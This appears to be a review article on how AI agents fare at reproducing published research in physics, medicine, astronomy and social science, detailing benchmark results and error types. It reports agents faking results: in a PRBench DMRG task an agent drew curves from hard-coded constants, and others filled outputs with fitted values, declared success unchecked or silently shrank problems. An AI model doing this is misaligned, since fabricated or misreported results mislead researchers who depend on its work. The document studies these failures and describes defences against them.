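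One paper describes a machine-learning model that considers a single feature each time it splits the data, but the paper's code considers all of them. An agent that follows the text does not reproduce the advantage that the paper reports. The code sets "max_features=1.0". In the scikit-learn library, 1.0 means all features and 1 means one feature, which may explain the mix-up. Using all features is also the default for the library's regression forests, so an agent that ignored the text and kept the default would probably have got the published result.

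Another paper reports a score of about 0.59 for how well its method separates groups of quantum states. Reproducing that score requires a two-step procedure that the paper does not mention. Du and colleagues got 0.24 when they applied the written procedure to the paper's own data.

### Why agents accepted strange output

Most of these errors raise no error message. In a computational electrodynamics task, Codex's scripts ran without an error message but produced no data. PRBench reports that agents almost never reasoned backwards from a strange result to its cause. The traces contain few of the checks that physicists routinely make, such as testing a special case with a known answer.

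One likely reason is that an agent can see where to look after a crash, but not after misplacing a pulse. Another is that agents' checks can share the fault they are meant to find. Reviewers in *FrontierPhysics* found weak reasoning, a typical form of which was circular checking, where the agent's test relies on the same wrong assumption as its result. Weak reasoning affected 48% of the 143 GPT-6 Astra runs first marked as failures, and poor intuition affected 34%. Some agents noticed a problem but kept adjusting an unrelated part of the calculation.

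Agents may also never look at the figures they produce. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, had Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, an established program for calculating the properties of materials. In the 61 sessions Huang inspected, the agent never opened a figure it had drawn, noticed a problem and redrew it.

But the same agent could investigate a discrepancy between numbers. For tungsten disulphide, it calculated an energy splitting of 429 thousandths of an electronvolt, while the paper gave 571. Its value for a related material agreed with the paper to within 2%, which made a general fault in its method unlikely. Measured values are 400 to 410, so the agent was probably closer to the truth. Huang instructed the agent to compare its results with the paper's, which may be why it investigated the difference. PRBench's agents could also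 see the published figures, so an agent with access to the answer won't necessarily check its work against it.

Human authors also publish impossible values. Du and colleagues describe a published figure that is supposed to show the variance of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. Such a variance can never exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the values are 0 and half are 1, but the figure contains a value of 0.49. The code behind the figure had computed the variance of a different quantity, a distance used in the formula for the first. This is the same kind of conceptual error as reading k as κ.

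### The simulation that never ran

The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) is a method for simulating chains of quantum particles. If each particle has two states, every added particle doubles the number of states of the chain, so a chain of 20 particles has about a million states and a chain of 100 has about 10³⁰. DMRG keeps only the most important states. It first builds the chain piece by piece, making rough choices about which states to keep, and then sweeps back and forth along the finished chain to improve those choices.

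In PRBench's DMRG task, one agent wrote a program that appeared to contain every stage of the algorithm, but the sweeping stage just repeated the build-up. The scripts for the figures drew exponential decay curves from constants the agent had typed into the code, without using the simulation. The files had the right format, but the data in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

PRBench reports that agents fabricated results in several tasks. They usually did so after a real attempt crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. Instead of finding the cause, the agent filled the output files using a rough formula or values fitted by hand. Other agents given the DMRG task did compute their results, but switched to a brute-force method that works only for short chains.

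The instructions forbade hard-coded output. The builders suggest that agents forget early instructions over a long session, which is plausible. Another reason may be that the task asks for files, which an agent can fill as easily with a formula as with a simulation. The invented data scored close to zero only because the graders had reference data for comparison.

*PAPERBENCHX* partly defends against this. Its evaluators delete the agent's output, rerun the submitted code in a clean environment, and credit only what the rerun produces. Rerunning alone would not have caught the DMRG agent, because its scripts would have drawn the same curves again. But the evaluators also require the raw simulation output behind each reported value, and this agent had none that matched its curves.

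### Do high methodology scores prove understanding?

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78% for methodology. Agents did well on this dimension by describing the method correctly in a written analysis, which an agent can do by paraphrasing a methods section without understanding what it implies. The score therefore doesn't establish that the model understood the physics and made only coding errors. In the DMRG task, agents often explained correctly how the method discards unimportant states, then wrote code that failed to discard them.

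Zhang and colleagues used a more revealing test, changing a problem's conditions and asking what follows. Without tools, Qwen3.7-Max fully solved 52% of the problems that asked for a published derivation, but only 19% of those with altered conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68% and 74%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different problems, but it suggests that some models can restate physics but not extend it, while others can do both, a difference that PRBench's methodology score cannot show.

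### Is the threshold too strict?

The end-to-end criterion is harsh because one bad figure can make an otherwise good reproduction fail. Zhang and colleagues' results on published derivations show how much correct work an all-or-nothing rule can hide. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right but only 68% of the problems entirely right. Of the 133 incomplete answers from all five models, 78 missed only one part.

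PRBench's agents usually weren't this close. The best agent averaged 21% for data accuracy, so it can have scored 50% or more on at most 42% of its attempts. A looser threshold would have produced some passes, but not many.

Faulty grading is a more serious worry. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine answers on six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, they traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to the grader or to a flawed question or answer key. One grading program rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% before the audit and 88% on the 54 problems that remained after it.

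PRBench was not one of the six, and nobody seems to have audited it in this way. It compares columns of numbers, so the grader cannot mark an equivalent formula wrong, but some tolerances could be too tight. Tight tolerances don't explain the failures described above. The particle energies in the nucleus task were off by 12 to 28 times the tolerance, and a pulse outside its window would fail any sensible test.

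### Forty-nine out of fifty

There seem to be no PRBench scores for the models of late 2026, but agents have clearly improved on similar work. Du and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 in Claude Code reproduced about 93% of 59 papers, after experts had corrected the papers' faults where they could and dropped a 60th paper that they could not repair. Each task was easier than a PRBench task because it covered a single result. For the paper with the unmentioned procedure, the experts asked only for the overall conclusion, because no one could recover the exact values from the text. Weaker agents still failed in familiar ways, by declaring success without checking, substituting a less demanding calculation, or shrinking the problem without saying so.

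The results in *TheoPhysEval*, from October 2026, are higher still. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web access, solved 49 of 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find the equation behind a given curve. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 46.

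GPT-6 Astra is much newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the gap between 49 out of 50 and PRBench's zero reflects both the model and the task. Comparing the same model across tasks is more informative. GPT-6 Astra, also running in Codex, fully reproduced only 14% of the papers in *PAPERBENCHX* and passed 23% of its attempts at *FrontierPhysics*. Most of the difference between these results and 49 out of 50 must come from the tasks and how they are scored.

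The main difference is probably who chooses the details of the calculation. For *TheoPhysEval*, one expert originally asked how often axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. To get a single checkable answer, the organisers added the material's refractive index, a formula for its electrical response, the axion's speed and mass, and the units of the answer. An agent reproducing a paper has to find or infer all such details itself, and several of PRBench's agents went wrong doing this. The organisers of *TheoPhysEval* still found two problems later whose conventions were incompletely specified, and had to accept more than one answer.

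A paper also contains more things to get right, but this explains only part of the difference. If a paper amounted to eight calculations and an agent had an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it would get all eight right 85% of the time, far above 14%. The difference also depends on what counts as success. *TheoPhysEval* checks only the final answer, while *PAPERBENCHX* has a median of 38 criteria per task, which cover the model, the run and the evidence for the claim. Agents did worst on the evidence. For 71 of the 93 papers, no agent achieved a full reproduction.

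Chandra and colleagues caution against reading their result as a measure of research ability. A physicist first has to find a good question and turn it into a definite calculation, but their agents were given the calculation.

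## Medical data: wrong patient groups, denominators and endpoints

Much medical research needs simpler arithmetic than physics. A cancer rate, for example, is the number of cases divided by the number of people. The hard part is deciding which cases and people to count. Researchers call the group of patients in a study its cohort.

Two studies from autumn 2026 indicate roughly how often agents get such decisions wrong. In one, an agent reproduced 77% of the claims in 20 cancer papers, and its own mistakes accounted for only about a ninth of the failures. In the other, an agent wrote sound plans for an eye study but repeatedly made the same coding mistakes.

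### Twenty papers from one cancer registry

SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results) is a US registry that has collected records of cancer patients, their treatment and their survival since 1973. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents SEER-Repro, a benchmark built from 20 papers that use these data. Ten are the most cited papers that met the selection criteria, and the other ten are more recent.

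The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, and it wrote its own code. It had about 5 million case records, tables of county populations, 40 manuals and reference pages, and the full text of each paper. Unlike the agents in ReplicationBench, it could also see the published result, which it was supposed to use only as a check, so its score is not comparable with theirs.

Liu and colleagues split the papers' 901 findings into 2,190 claims, most of them a single number. A number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value, and as close if it was within 10%. A language model also read the agent's report and gave no credit for an unsound method, even if the number matched. The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4%), came close on 76 and failed on 420. Its success rate ranged from 99.5% for a paper on bone cancer survival to 53% for one on cervical cancer.

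### Why 420 claims failed

| Cause | Claims | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data unavailable | 212 | 50% |
| Other data problems, such as revised records | 39 | 9% |
| Agent's own error | 48 | 11% |
| Paper does not specify the analysis | 47 | 11% |
| Agent had to approximate software it lacked | 28 | 7% |
| Suspected fault in the claim or its grading | 20 | 5% |
| Unclear | 26 | 6% |

The SEER registry changes over time, so an agent can follow a paper exactly and still get a different count. In 2020, SEER dropped about 10,000 borderline cases, mostly ovarian tumours, that earlier papers could include. There were no data for 212 claims. The agent reproduced 86% of the others, and its own errors explain 23% of the failures among them.

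Of the agent's 48 errors, 25 were departures from the paper's method or comparison. Another 13 were wrong cohorts, 6 were wrong denominators or faulty age standardisation, 3 were errors of statistical inference, and one was an analysis the agent skipped.

These counts are approximate. A language model made the diagnoses from the agent's reports and the grading records, and Liu and colleagues then reviewed them against the saved evidence. This method is weaker than comparing the agent's code with the original authors' code, as some social scientists have done. The count also misses any mistake that moved a number by less than 5% and passed the check on methods. But one mistake can make several claims fail. An agent that selects the wrong patients may get their average age, median age and age range wrong, which counts as three failed claims.

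### Three mistakes that look like normal results

The diagnostic scheme covers wrong denominators, faulty age standardisation and mishandled survival data. The numbers in these three illustrations are invented.

Suppose a registry covers four counties with 2 million people and records 600 cases of a cancer in a year, a rate of 30 per 100,000. The population file covers the whole state, which has 5 million people, and the agent does not select the four counties. Its code divides 600 by 5 million and gets 12 per 100,000, which is also a plausible cancer rate.

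The mistake can also create a false trend. Ten years later, the four counties have 2.2 million people and 660 cases, so the true rate is still 30 per 100,000. But the state has grown to 6.6 million people, so the agent, dividing by the state population, gets 10 and reports a 17% decline. An agent could easily make this mistake in SEER-Repro, whose population tables cover counties in every state.

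The second mistake concerns age. Cancer is much more common in old people, so a region with many of them has more cases even if living there is no more dangerous. Age standardisation corrects for this. The researcher calculates each region's rate for each age group, then averages those rates, weighting them by the age mix of a standard population that is the same for every region. Here the standard population is 80% people under 65 and 20% people aged 65 or over.

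| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases / people under 65 | 54 / 90,000 | 35 / 70,000 |
| Cases / people 65 and over | 60 / 10,000 | 150 / 30,000 |
| Crude rate per 100,000 | 114 | 185 |
| Age-standardised rate per 100,000 | 168 | 140 |

Region A has the higher rate in both age groups (60 against 50 per 100,000 among younger people, and 600 against 500 among older people), but an agent that skips the age standardisation reports a higher rate for region B. Both crude rates are arithmetically correct, so nothing in the output looks wrong. The standardised rates also depend on the standard population. If only 10% of it is 65 or over, the same data give 114 per 100,000 for region A and 95 for region B, so a paper that doesn't name its standard population leaves out information needed to reproduce its rates.

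Agents made a similar mistake with real data in *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility* (Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which had agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduce five Alzheimer's studies. In one, the agents left age, sex and education out of a regression that should have adjusted for them. They may have lacked the necessary details, since some of the papers referred readers to earlier publications that the agents did not have.

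The third mistake concerns patients whom a study loses track of. Suppose a doctor follows 100 patients for five years. Twenty die in the first two years. At the end of the second year, 40 of the survivors move away and the doctor loses touch with them. Of the 40 who stay, 20 die by the end of the fifth year.

The 40 who moved are "censored", meaning the doctor knows they lived for two years but knows nothing about them after that. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, counts each patient only for as long as the doctor could observe them. Eighty percent of the patients survived the first two years, and half of those still under observation survived the next three, so the estimated five-year survival is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

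An agent might treat everyone without a date of death as alive at five years, count 60 survivors out of 100, and report 60%. If it instead drops the 40 who moved, it gets 20 out of 60, or 33%. Both figures, like the 40%, are plausible for a serious cancer. Even the 40% depends on the assumption that the patients who moved did about as well as those who stayed.

The agent can also choose the wrong endpoint, the event that the study counts. If the paper's endpoint is death from cancer and ten of the first 20 deaths were from heart attacks, the right answer is about 45%.

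The published breakdown of the 420 failures does not list survival-analysis errors, although the scheme had a category for them. The eye study does include one such type of error, incorrect censoring, among the agent's silent errors.

### Good plans and repeated mistakes

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. An earlier study had followed 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, for up to 12 years of injection treatment. The data and code from that study were public.

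The agent had three tasks: proposing research questions, writing and carrying out its own analysis plan for three stated outcomes, and carrying out a plan that the researchers had written from the original paper's methods section. It did each task three times in each of three modes, which ranged from a chat window to working independently on a computer, for a total of 27 runs, 18 of which involved analysing the data. The agent never received the paper or its code. A researcher with six years' experience compared its results with the original ones and read the code wherever they differed. The person who did the original analysis confirmed the findings.

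The agent chose the right statistical methods in all nine of its own plans, but in seven of the nine runs it analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 for the first outcome, the time until an eye could read 70 letters on a sight chart. Wu and colleagues traced the error to a strict inequality, which excludes values exactly on a cut-off. The agent made this mistake in all six runs in the two less independent modes, so repeating the analysis in either mode to check it would have given the same wrong number each time.

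The researchers' plan defined who belonged in the cohort, and seven of the eight completed runs that used it got the cohort size right. (According to the paper's text, all eight did, but its table lists 5,809 eyes for one.) But in these runs the agent included the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the plan excluded it and gave the reason.

This distorted the hazard ratio, which measures how much faster an event happens in one group than in another. In the original analysis, eyes that could read five more letters than others at the start reached the 70-letter mark at 1.434 times the rate. Four of the eight runs got ratios between 1.219 and 1.264, and the other four got results close to the original.

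Wu and colleagues are not entirely clear about this error. They write in the text that the plan excluded the injection count, but in a note to their results table they call it "a required variable" that the agent failed to treat as changing over time. Perhaps the plan required the count in the data but not in the model's formula. If so, the mistake is understandable, though the agent also made it in a run where its own plan had excluded the count.

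The worst of the completed runs split the eyes' follow-up into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949, which raised the model's concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how well a model predicts which eyes reach the outcome first, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mistake therefore made the model look better than it was. In the same run, eyes with better sight at the start appeared to keep good sight for a shorter time, the reverse of the original result. The agent called this paradoxical and wrote an explanation for it instead of looking for a bug.

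A good plan did not guarantee good code. The two best plans led to some of the worst results, and the least specific plan led to one of the most accurate cohorts. There were only nine plans, so this could be chance, but a supervisor who approves a plan still has to read the code.

The related study *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) suggests that errors of this kind are common in medical work. Agents in the study extracted information from clinical trial protocols. In each task, they failed to produce usable output in at most 3.6% of the failing runs. When agents had to copy out a trial's eligibility criteria, in 88% of the failing runs they found the right section but did not reproduce it exactly, which can change its clinical meaning.

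### Why the two studies found such different error rates

In SEER-Repro, the agent's own errors account for 48 of 2,190 claims, or about 2%. In the eye study, 12 of the 17 completed runs got either the first cohort or its main hazard ratio wrong. The rates differ partly because the first is per claim and the second is per run, so a run with dozens of correct numbers and a single error could count as wrong in the second while hardly affecting the first.

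The agent in SEER-Repro could also see the published answer, which gave it a reason to recheck its work when its own number differed. Claude had no such cue in the eye study. When the researchers asked it about that study in a separate session, it gave the published cohort size of 5,978, but it did not use this figure to question the 5,794 it had calculated. The eye study's models are also harder to build than a cancer rate. We cannot tell how much each of these differences matters, particularly because the two studies used different AI models.

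The kinds of error in the two studies are more alike. Wrong cohorts appear in both. The largest group of agent errors in SEER-Repro is departures from the paper's method, which would include adding a variable that the plan excludes.

### Mistake or defensible alternative?

Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes, because two statisticians can analyse the same patients in slightly different ways and both be right. Liu and colleagues used a scheme with a category for this, "valid alternative estimate", but their published breakdown omits it. Some of these cases are probably among the 39 claims with other data problems. Others could be among the 25 departures from the paper's method, which count against the agent.

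The size of a mismatch is a poor indicator of whether it is a mistake. This table applies SEER-Repro's 5% and 10% limits to numbers from the eye study.

| Agent's number | Original | Difference | Verdict on the number alone | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,794 eyes | 5,978 | 3% | Reproduced | Left out eyes exactly on a cut-off |
| Hazard ratio 1.329 | 1.434 | 7% | Close | Added the injection count |
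| Concordance 0.867 | 0.749 | 16% | Not reproduced | Used too many intervals |
| Hazard ratio 1.075 | 1.434 | 25% | Not reproduced | Measured per letter, not per five letters |

The largest difference, in the last row, comes from the units and not from a statistical error. A ratio of 1.075 per letter is 1.075⁵ = 1.436 per five letters, almost exactly the original value. SEER-Repro's grader takes units into account and checks the method, so it might have graded some of these cases differently.

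Dobbins and colleagues seem to have been too strict in a similar case. An Alzheimer's study used white patients as the comparison group, while the agents used black patients. Dobbins and colleagues marked this choice as unjustified because the numbers did not match. But changing the comparison group in a linear regression does not change the model, and subtraction recovers the original differences. They acknowledge that their grading did not allow for legitimate alternatives.

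The objection also partly applies to the missing 184 eyes. Wu and colleagues say that the agent defaults to strict inequalities when nobody specifies the boundary, so the omission was partly due to underspecification. The omission also did little harm, as the median time to reach 70 letters was about two years in every completed run. The objection does not apply to adding a variable that the plan excluded, because the agent's task was to follow the plan.

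The original analysis had weaknesses. It ignored that some eyes belonged to the same patient, and several variables broke an assumption of the model. Fixing these problems would have been a good reason to get different numbers, but the agents did not depart from the original to improve it. None of them tested the assumption until the researchers told them to, after which they ran the requested checks in 17 of 18 runs.

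Agents also do not reliably judge which analysis choices are defensible. In a separate part of their study, Liu and colleagues asked agents to test whether reasonable changes to an analysis would overturn its conclusions. For the bone cancer paper, GPT-5.6 Sol selected patients by the location of the tumour instead of using the registry's category for bones and joints. This added 3,974 records and turned a non-significant improvement in survival into a significant one. A co-author with medical expertise judged that the new group was a different disease population and that the original choice was probably better.

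That co-author reviewed ten such cases and found none in which a defensible alternative analysis clearly overturned the paper's conclusion, though one case remains open. The paper in that case attributed the rise in a rare melanoma mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity, after testing the trends for nasal and other tumours separately. An agent compared the two trends directly and found no significant difference, so the paper may have overstated the role of nasal tumours.

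Looser grading would turn some failures into passes, but probably not most of them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, had agents reproduce 162 studies of hospital patients. An agent matched a published effect if it found the same direction and agreed on whether the effect was statistically significant. Even so, the best agent, running the older Claude Sonnet 4, fully succeeded on only 39.9% of the studies. They also required each agent to submit its table of patients before answering any questions, so a grader can check directly for a wrong cohort instead of inferring it from the final numbers.

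## A star-distance correction the agents read but did not use

In September 2026, a research team funded by China's Zhejiang Province described how it had agents reproduce *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way* (Rix, Chandra and colleagues, 2022), a study of old stars near the centre of our galaxy. Rix and colleagues write that their distance measurements need a small correction. The agents read this but left the correction out of their calculation, and did not see that one of the main results depended on it.

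### Parallax and the Gaia offset

As the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars seem to shift slightly against the distant background. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from the size of this shift, called the parallax. The distance in kiloparsecs (one is about 3,260 light years) is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds (mas; there are 3.6 million in a degree). A star with a parallax of 0.125 mas is 8 kiloparsecs away.

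The European satellite Gaia measured the parallaxes of nearly 1.5 billion objects for its third catalogue, but the measured values tend to be slightly too low. Lindegren, Bastian and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Gaia Early Data Release 3* using quasars, bright galaxy centres so distant that their parallax should be practically zero. Gaia's median parallax for them was about −0.017 mas. Astronomers therefore add a correction to Gaia's parallaxes, and Rix and colleagues chose 0.02 mas.

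This is a tiny angle, about the width of a human hair seen from 1,000 kilometres away. It hardly matters for nearby stars, but it matters a lot for distant ones:

| True distance (kpc) | True parallax (mas) | Reading if 0.02 too low (mas) | Distance from that reading (kpc) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 4.3 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 19% |
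| 12 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 15.8 | 32% |

Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of stars, but the offset does not, because it shifts most of Gaia's parallaxes in the same direction. An agent might still dismiss the correction because it is no larger than the measurement error, which is roughly 0.025 mas for a typical old star near the galaxy's centre.

### The right picture with the wrong numbers

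Rix and colleagues looked for stars low in metals, which in astronomy are all elements heavier than helium. Earlier stars produced most of these elements, so the oldest stars contain little of them. The stars with less than about 3% of the Sun's proportion of metals were concentrated around the galaxy's centre.

The agents recovered this qualitative result every time. This was an easy test, because the crowding is visible on a map of the sky even without distances.

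The agents' star count was further off, at about 30,000, while Rix and colleagues give about 18,000 in some parts of their paper and about 20,000 in others. One guess is that the agents missed an easily overlooked step, in which Rix and colleagues removed 2% of their full sample of 2 million stars because those stars were hot and reddened by dust. Hot stars show only weak traces of metals, so a program could mistake them for metal-poor ones. If a quarter of these 40,000 stars were mistaken for metal-poor ones, the metal-poor sample would grow by 10,000.

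The agents also missed the published size of the population, 2.7 kiloparsecs. To get this number, Rix and colleagues assumed that the density of the stars falls off along a bell curve in every direction from the galaxy's centre. They then looked for the width of the curve, σ, that makes the observed parallaxes most likely. In a given direction, the model expects the number of stars with parallax ϖ to be proportional to

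ϖ⁻⁴ × ρ(R, σ)

where ρ is the density at distance R from the galaxy's centre. The factor ϖ⁻⁴ comes from geometry. A cone of sky widens with distance, and a small step in parallax covers a longer stretch of space when the parallax is small. Each of these effects contributes a factor of 1/ϖ².

Without the correction, the stars appear too far away. Those at the centre, 8.2 kiloparsecs from us, seem to be at 9.8. A star 2.7 kiloparsecs behind the centre seems to be 5.7 behind it, and a star 2.7 in front seems to be only 2.0 in front. The model keeps the centre at its true distance, so it should need a wider bell curve to cover the displaced stars.

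### Twelve versions of one analysis

The team then set up twelve versions of the analysis, combining three definitions of the sample, with and without masking part of the sky, and with and without the parallax correction. They fixed the list in advance and did not use the published value to tune the versions, choose between them or decide when to stop. Without this rule, an agent could try combinations until one gave 2.7 and report only that one.

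The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only the version that used both the correction and the full sky matched the published value. The agents did not recognise that the correction mattered until this comparison showed its effect.

The team calls the correction the decisive information, which slightly overstates its importance. Six of the twelve versions include it, and five of those still missed 2.7, so the other choices must matter too.

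The match is also weak evidence that the agents had reproduced Rix and colleagues' method. The published value is "about 2.7", which could mean anything from 2.65 to 2.75. If the ten results between the lowest and the highest had landed at random, there would have been a roughly even chance that at least one fell in that window. Rix and colleagues also write that they modelled "the central regions less affected by dust", whereas the matching version used the full sky, so it may well have reached the published value by a different method.

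Eleven of the twelve versions failed as re-implementations, but the experiment mostly supports the paper as a robustness check. All twelve widths are far smaller than the 8.2 kiloparsecs between us and the galaxy's centre, so the old stars are concentrated around the centre in every version. Rix and colleagues present 2.7 kiloparsecs as a rough figure and leave rigorous modelling to later work.

### Finding a fact and seeing where it applies

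An agent asked which parallax correction the paper uses can search the text and answer "0.02 mas". To use that value in the fit, the agent must also recognize that the correction changes the data, and therefore everything computed from them, and that these stars are distant enough for 0.02 mas to make a difference. According to the team, the agents could retrieve explicit facts and carry out well-defined computations, but they were unreliable at making this kind of connection.

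Better search would not fix this, because the agents had already found the correction. A fixed rule, such as "always add 0.02 mas", would have helped here but could cause errors elsewhere. Lindegren and colleagues found that the offset varies with a star's brightness, colour and position, and say no definitive recipe is possible. For the stars in *Milky Way's warped disc traced by AGB stars* (2026), the median offset was −0.029 mas. Estimates from bright stars scatter widely, according to *Refining the Gaia DR3 Parallax Zero-point* (2026).

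The rule may also be out of date for new work. The European Space Agency released Gaia's fourth catalogue on 2 December 2026. It draws on 66 months of observations, twice as many as the third, according to CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026), a French press release. Astronomers will have to estimate a new offset for it. An agent that understands why the correction exists would know to look for the new value.

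*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem on a much larger scale. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered a piece of evidence but did not use it.

This figure needs some caution because a language model labelled the traces and the agents ran on older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b). The rate was also highest, at 82%, in routine workflow tasks, including some that the agents solved reliably. Ignoring a result must therefore often be harmless, though ignoring the parallax correction was not.

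The parallax case provides only limited evidence. It concerns one quantity in one paper, and the preprint has placeholders where it should identify the models and runs, so readers cannot tell how many agents missed the correction or whether a leading model of late 2026 would miss it too.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) suggests a better test. One group of agents would be told to run the fit with and without the correction. Another would have the same tools but no instruction about when to use them. If only the first group got the fit right, this would be good evidence that agents can make the comparison but do not realise they need to.

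### Was the paper unclear?

The agents' failure to use the correction is hard to blame on the paper. Rix and colleagues mention the correction a few paragraphs before the fit, in the same subsection, and write that "it matters" for stars at this distance. They then plot the parallaxes and fit a model to the plotted values.

The paper does not repeat the correction when it describes the fit, and it does not specify whether to add or subtract the 0.02 mas. An agent has to know the sign already or look it up in the cited work by Lindegren and colleagues. Subtracting the correction would make the error worse, placing a star that is 8 kiloparsecs away at almost 12.

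The defence is stronger for the other choices in the experiment. Rix and colleagues do not specify which regions count as "less affected by dust", and they give two sizes for what seems to be the same sample. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, argue that the main obstacle to automated reproduction is tacit knowledge, meaning decisions an agent cannot settle from the paper alone. The choice of regions is one such decision. Rix and colleagues give both the size of the correction and the reason for it, so applying it required little tacit knowledge.

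Lin and Sie (2026), in *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, describe a case where the text really was incomplete. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the methods section of an unpublished paper on icy bodies beyond Neptune, which Lin had co-written. Its method reconstructs a body's full spectrum from a few brightness measurements. All three models rebuilt the main procedure, but most of their programs treated quantities that vary together as independent, and all three models' error ranges were too narrow. The step that links these quantities was missing from the manuscript, and the astronomers added it before publication.

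When several different models leave out the same step, the text may be the cause. But models with similar training could also share a tendency to miss it, and Lin and Sie acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two explanations. In a test, they also added the missing step to the text explicitly, and some models used it while others largely ignored it.

### Thirteen papers from *Nature*

The team that studied the parallax case also had agents work on thirteen astronomy papers from the journal *Nature*. In eleven of them, it found at least one ambiguity that kept the paper from specifying a single path to the result. Language models examined the papers in two rounds, an adjudicator reconciled the findings, and people then reviewed them. The team acknowledges that another group might have classified some of the findings differently.

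Some of the findings are inconsistencies and omissions that would trouble any careful reader. A paper on the large-scale distribution of galaxies gives three different numbers of simulations (330, 1,000 and 200) for what seems to be the same test, and does not state how many angular bins it uses. A paper on a black hole in a star cluster omits the limits and step size of a search grid. Another, on satellites that interfere with telescopes, gives a space telescope's altitude as 650 kilometres in one passage and 700 in another.

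Other findings are less serious. One entry is about how to read a particle count of "1,0243", which is almost certainly 1,024³ with the superscript lost during text extraction. Three entries flag papers that give no tolerance for reproducing their results. Papers rarely give one, and the person running the test can choose it. The team warns that its entries are not claims of error, and that some may come from faulty text extraction or missing supplementary material.

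Eleven out of thirteen is therefore probably higher than the share of papers that would leave an astronomer stuck. In quantum physics, Du and colleagues found fault with 18 of 60 papers. The two figures come from different fields and use different standards, but both suggest that some of the fault lies in the papers and some in the agents. Kohler and colleagues found the same in social science.

An ambiguity also might not change the result. For the old stars, the team measured how much the answer changed when it varied three choices. It did not do this for the *Nature* papers, so some of the eleven might give nearly the same answer whichever choice an agent made.

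## Forty-eight social-science papers rebuilt without their code

When an agent's number differs from the published one, the original authors' code can show where the two analyses diverge. Kohler and colleagues made this comparison for 48 papers in economics and political science. Their agents recovered most of the published results without seeing the papers or the code, and the largest share of the mismatches seemed to come from details the papers left out. The recovery result looks fairly solid, but the explanation for the mismatches depends a good deal on who judges what caused them.

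### Four steps

The papers come from the Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to check published studies by rerunning their code. Kohler and colleagues started with 109 papers and kept those that the institute had fully reproduced and that had usable data and readable tables.

First, a language model reads each paper and describes its methods without giving any results. The description covers the data, variables, exclusions and statistical model behind each table. Another model copies the tables and blanks out the numbers.

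Second, an agent re-implements the analysis. It gets the description, the blank tables and the data, and writes a Python script to fill in each table. It is not allowed to open the paper, the original code or the results. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them.

Third, a program compares each number with the published one.

Fourth, an agent running GPT-5.4 in Codex compares the two sets of code and traces each difference back through the documents. Suppose the psychologists' code in the sleep study drops people who failed the attention check, and the reproducing agent's code keeps them. If the paper never mentions the rule, the paper is at fault. If the paper mentions it but the description omits it, the extraction step is at fault. If the description includes it, the reproducing agent is at fault.

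The first step makes the agent's job easier because the extracting model is instructed to follow every cross-reference and collect whatever bears on each table. The agents in the parallax case failed to apply a fact from one passage to a calculation in another, so good results with this help don't show that agents can now do it.

### What the agents had to match

Most of the important numbers in these papers are regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes, on average, when another rises by one unit. *The Wheels of Change* (Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek, 2022), one of the 48 papers, tests whether English districts with many watermills in 1086 had more wrights, the craftsmen who built mills and machines, in the eighteenth century. The coefficient in its simplest regression is 0.15, so each extra mill per inhabitant was associated with 0.15 extra wright apprentices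 per inhabitant.

The coefficient's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.02. If the same process had produced a different set of districts, the estimate would typically have differed by about that much. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.11 to 0.19.

Kohler and colleagues counted how many of the agents' coefficients fell inside the published intervals. They also graded every number by its percentage difference from the original:

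| Grade | Difference from the published number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Under 2% | 5 |
| B | 2% to under 20% | 4 |
| C | 20% to under 40% | 3 |
| D | 40% to under 60% | 2 |
| E | 60% or more, or the wrong sign | 1 |
| F | Number missing | Left out of the average |

For published values very close to zero, where percentage differences make little sense, the grade depends on the absolute difference. A table's grade is the average of the grades for its numbers, and a paper's grade is the average of its tables' grades.

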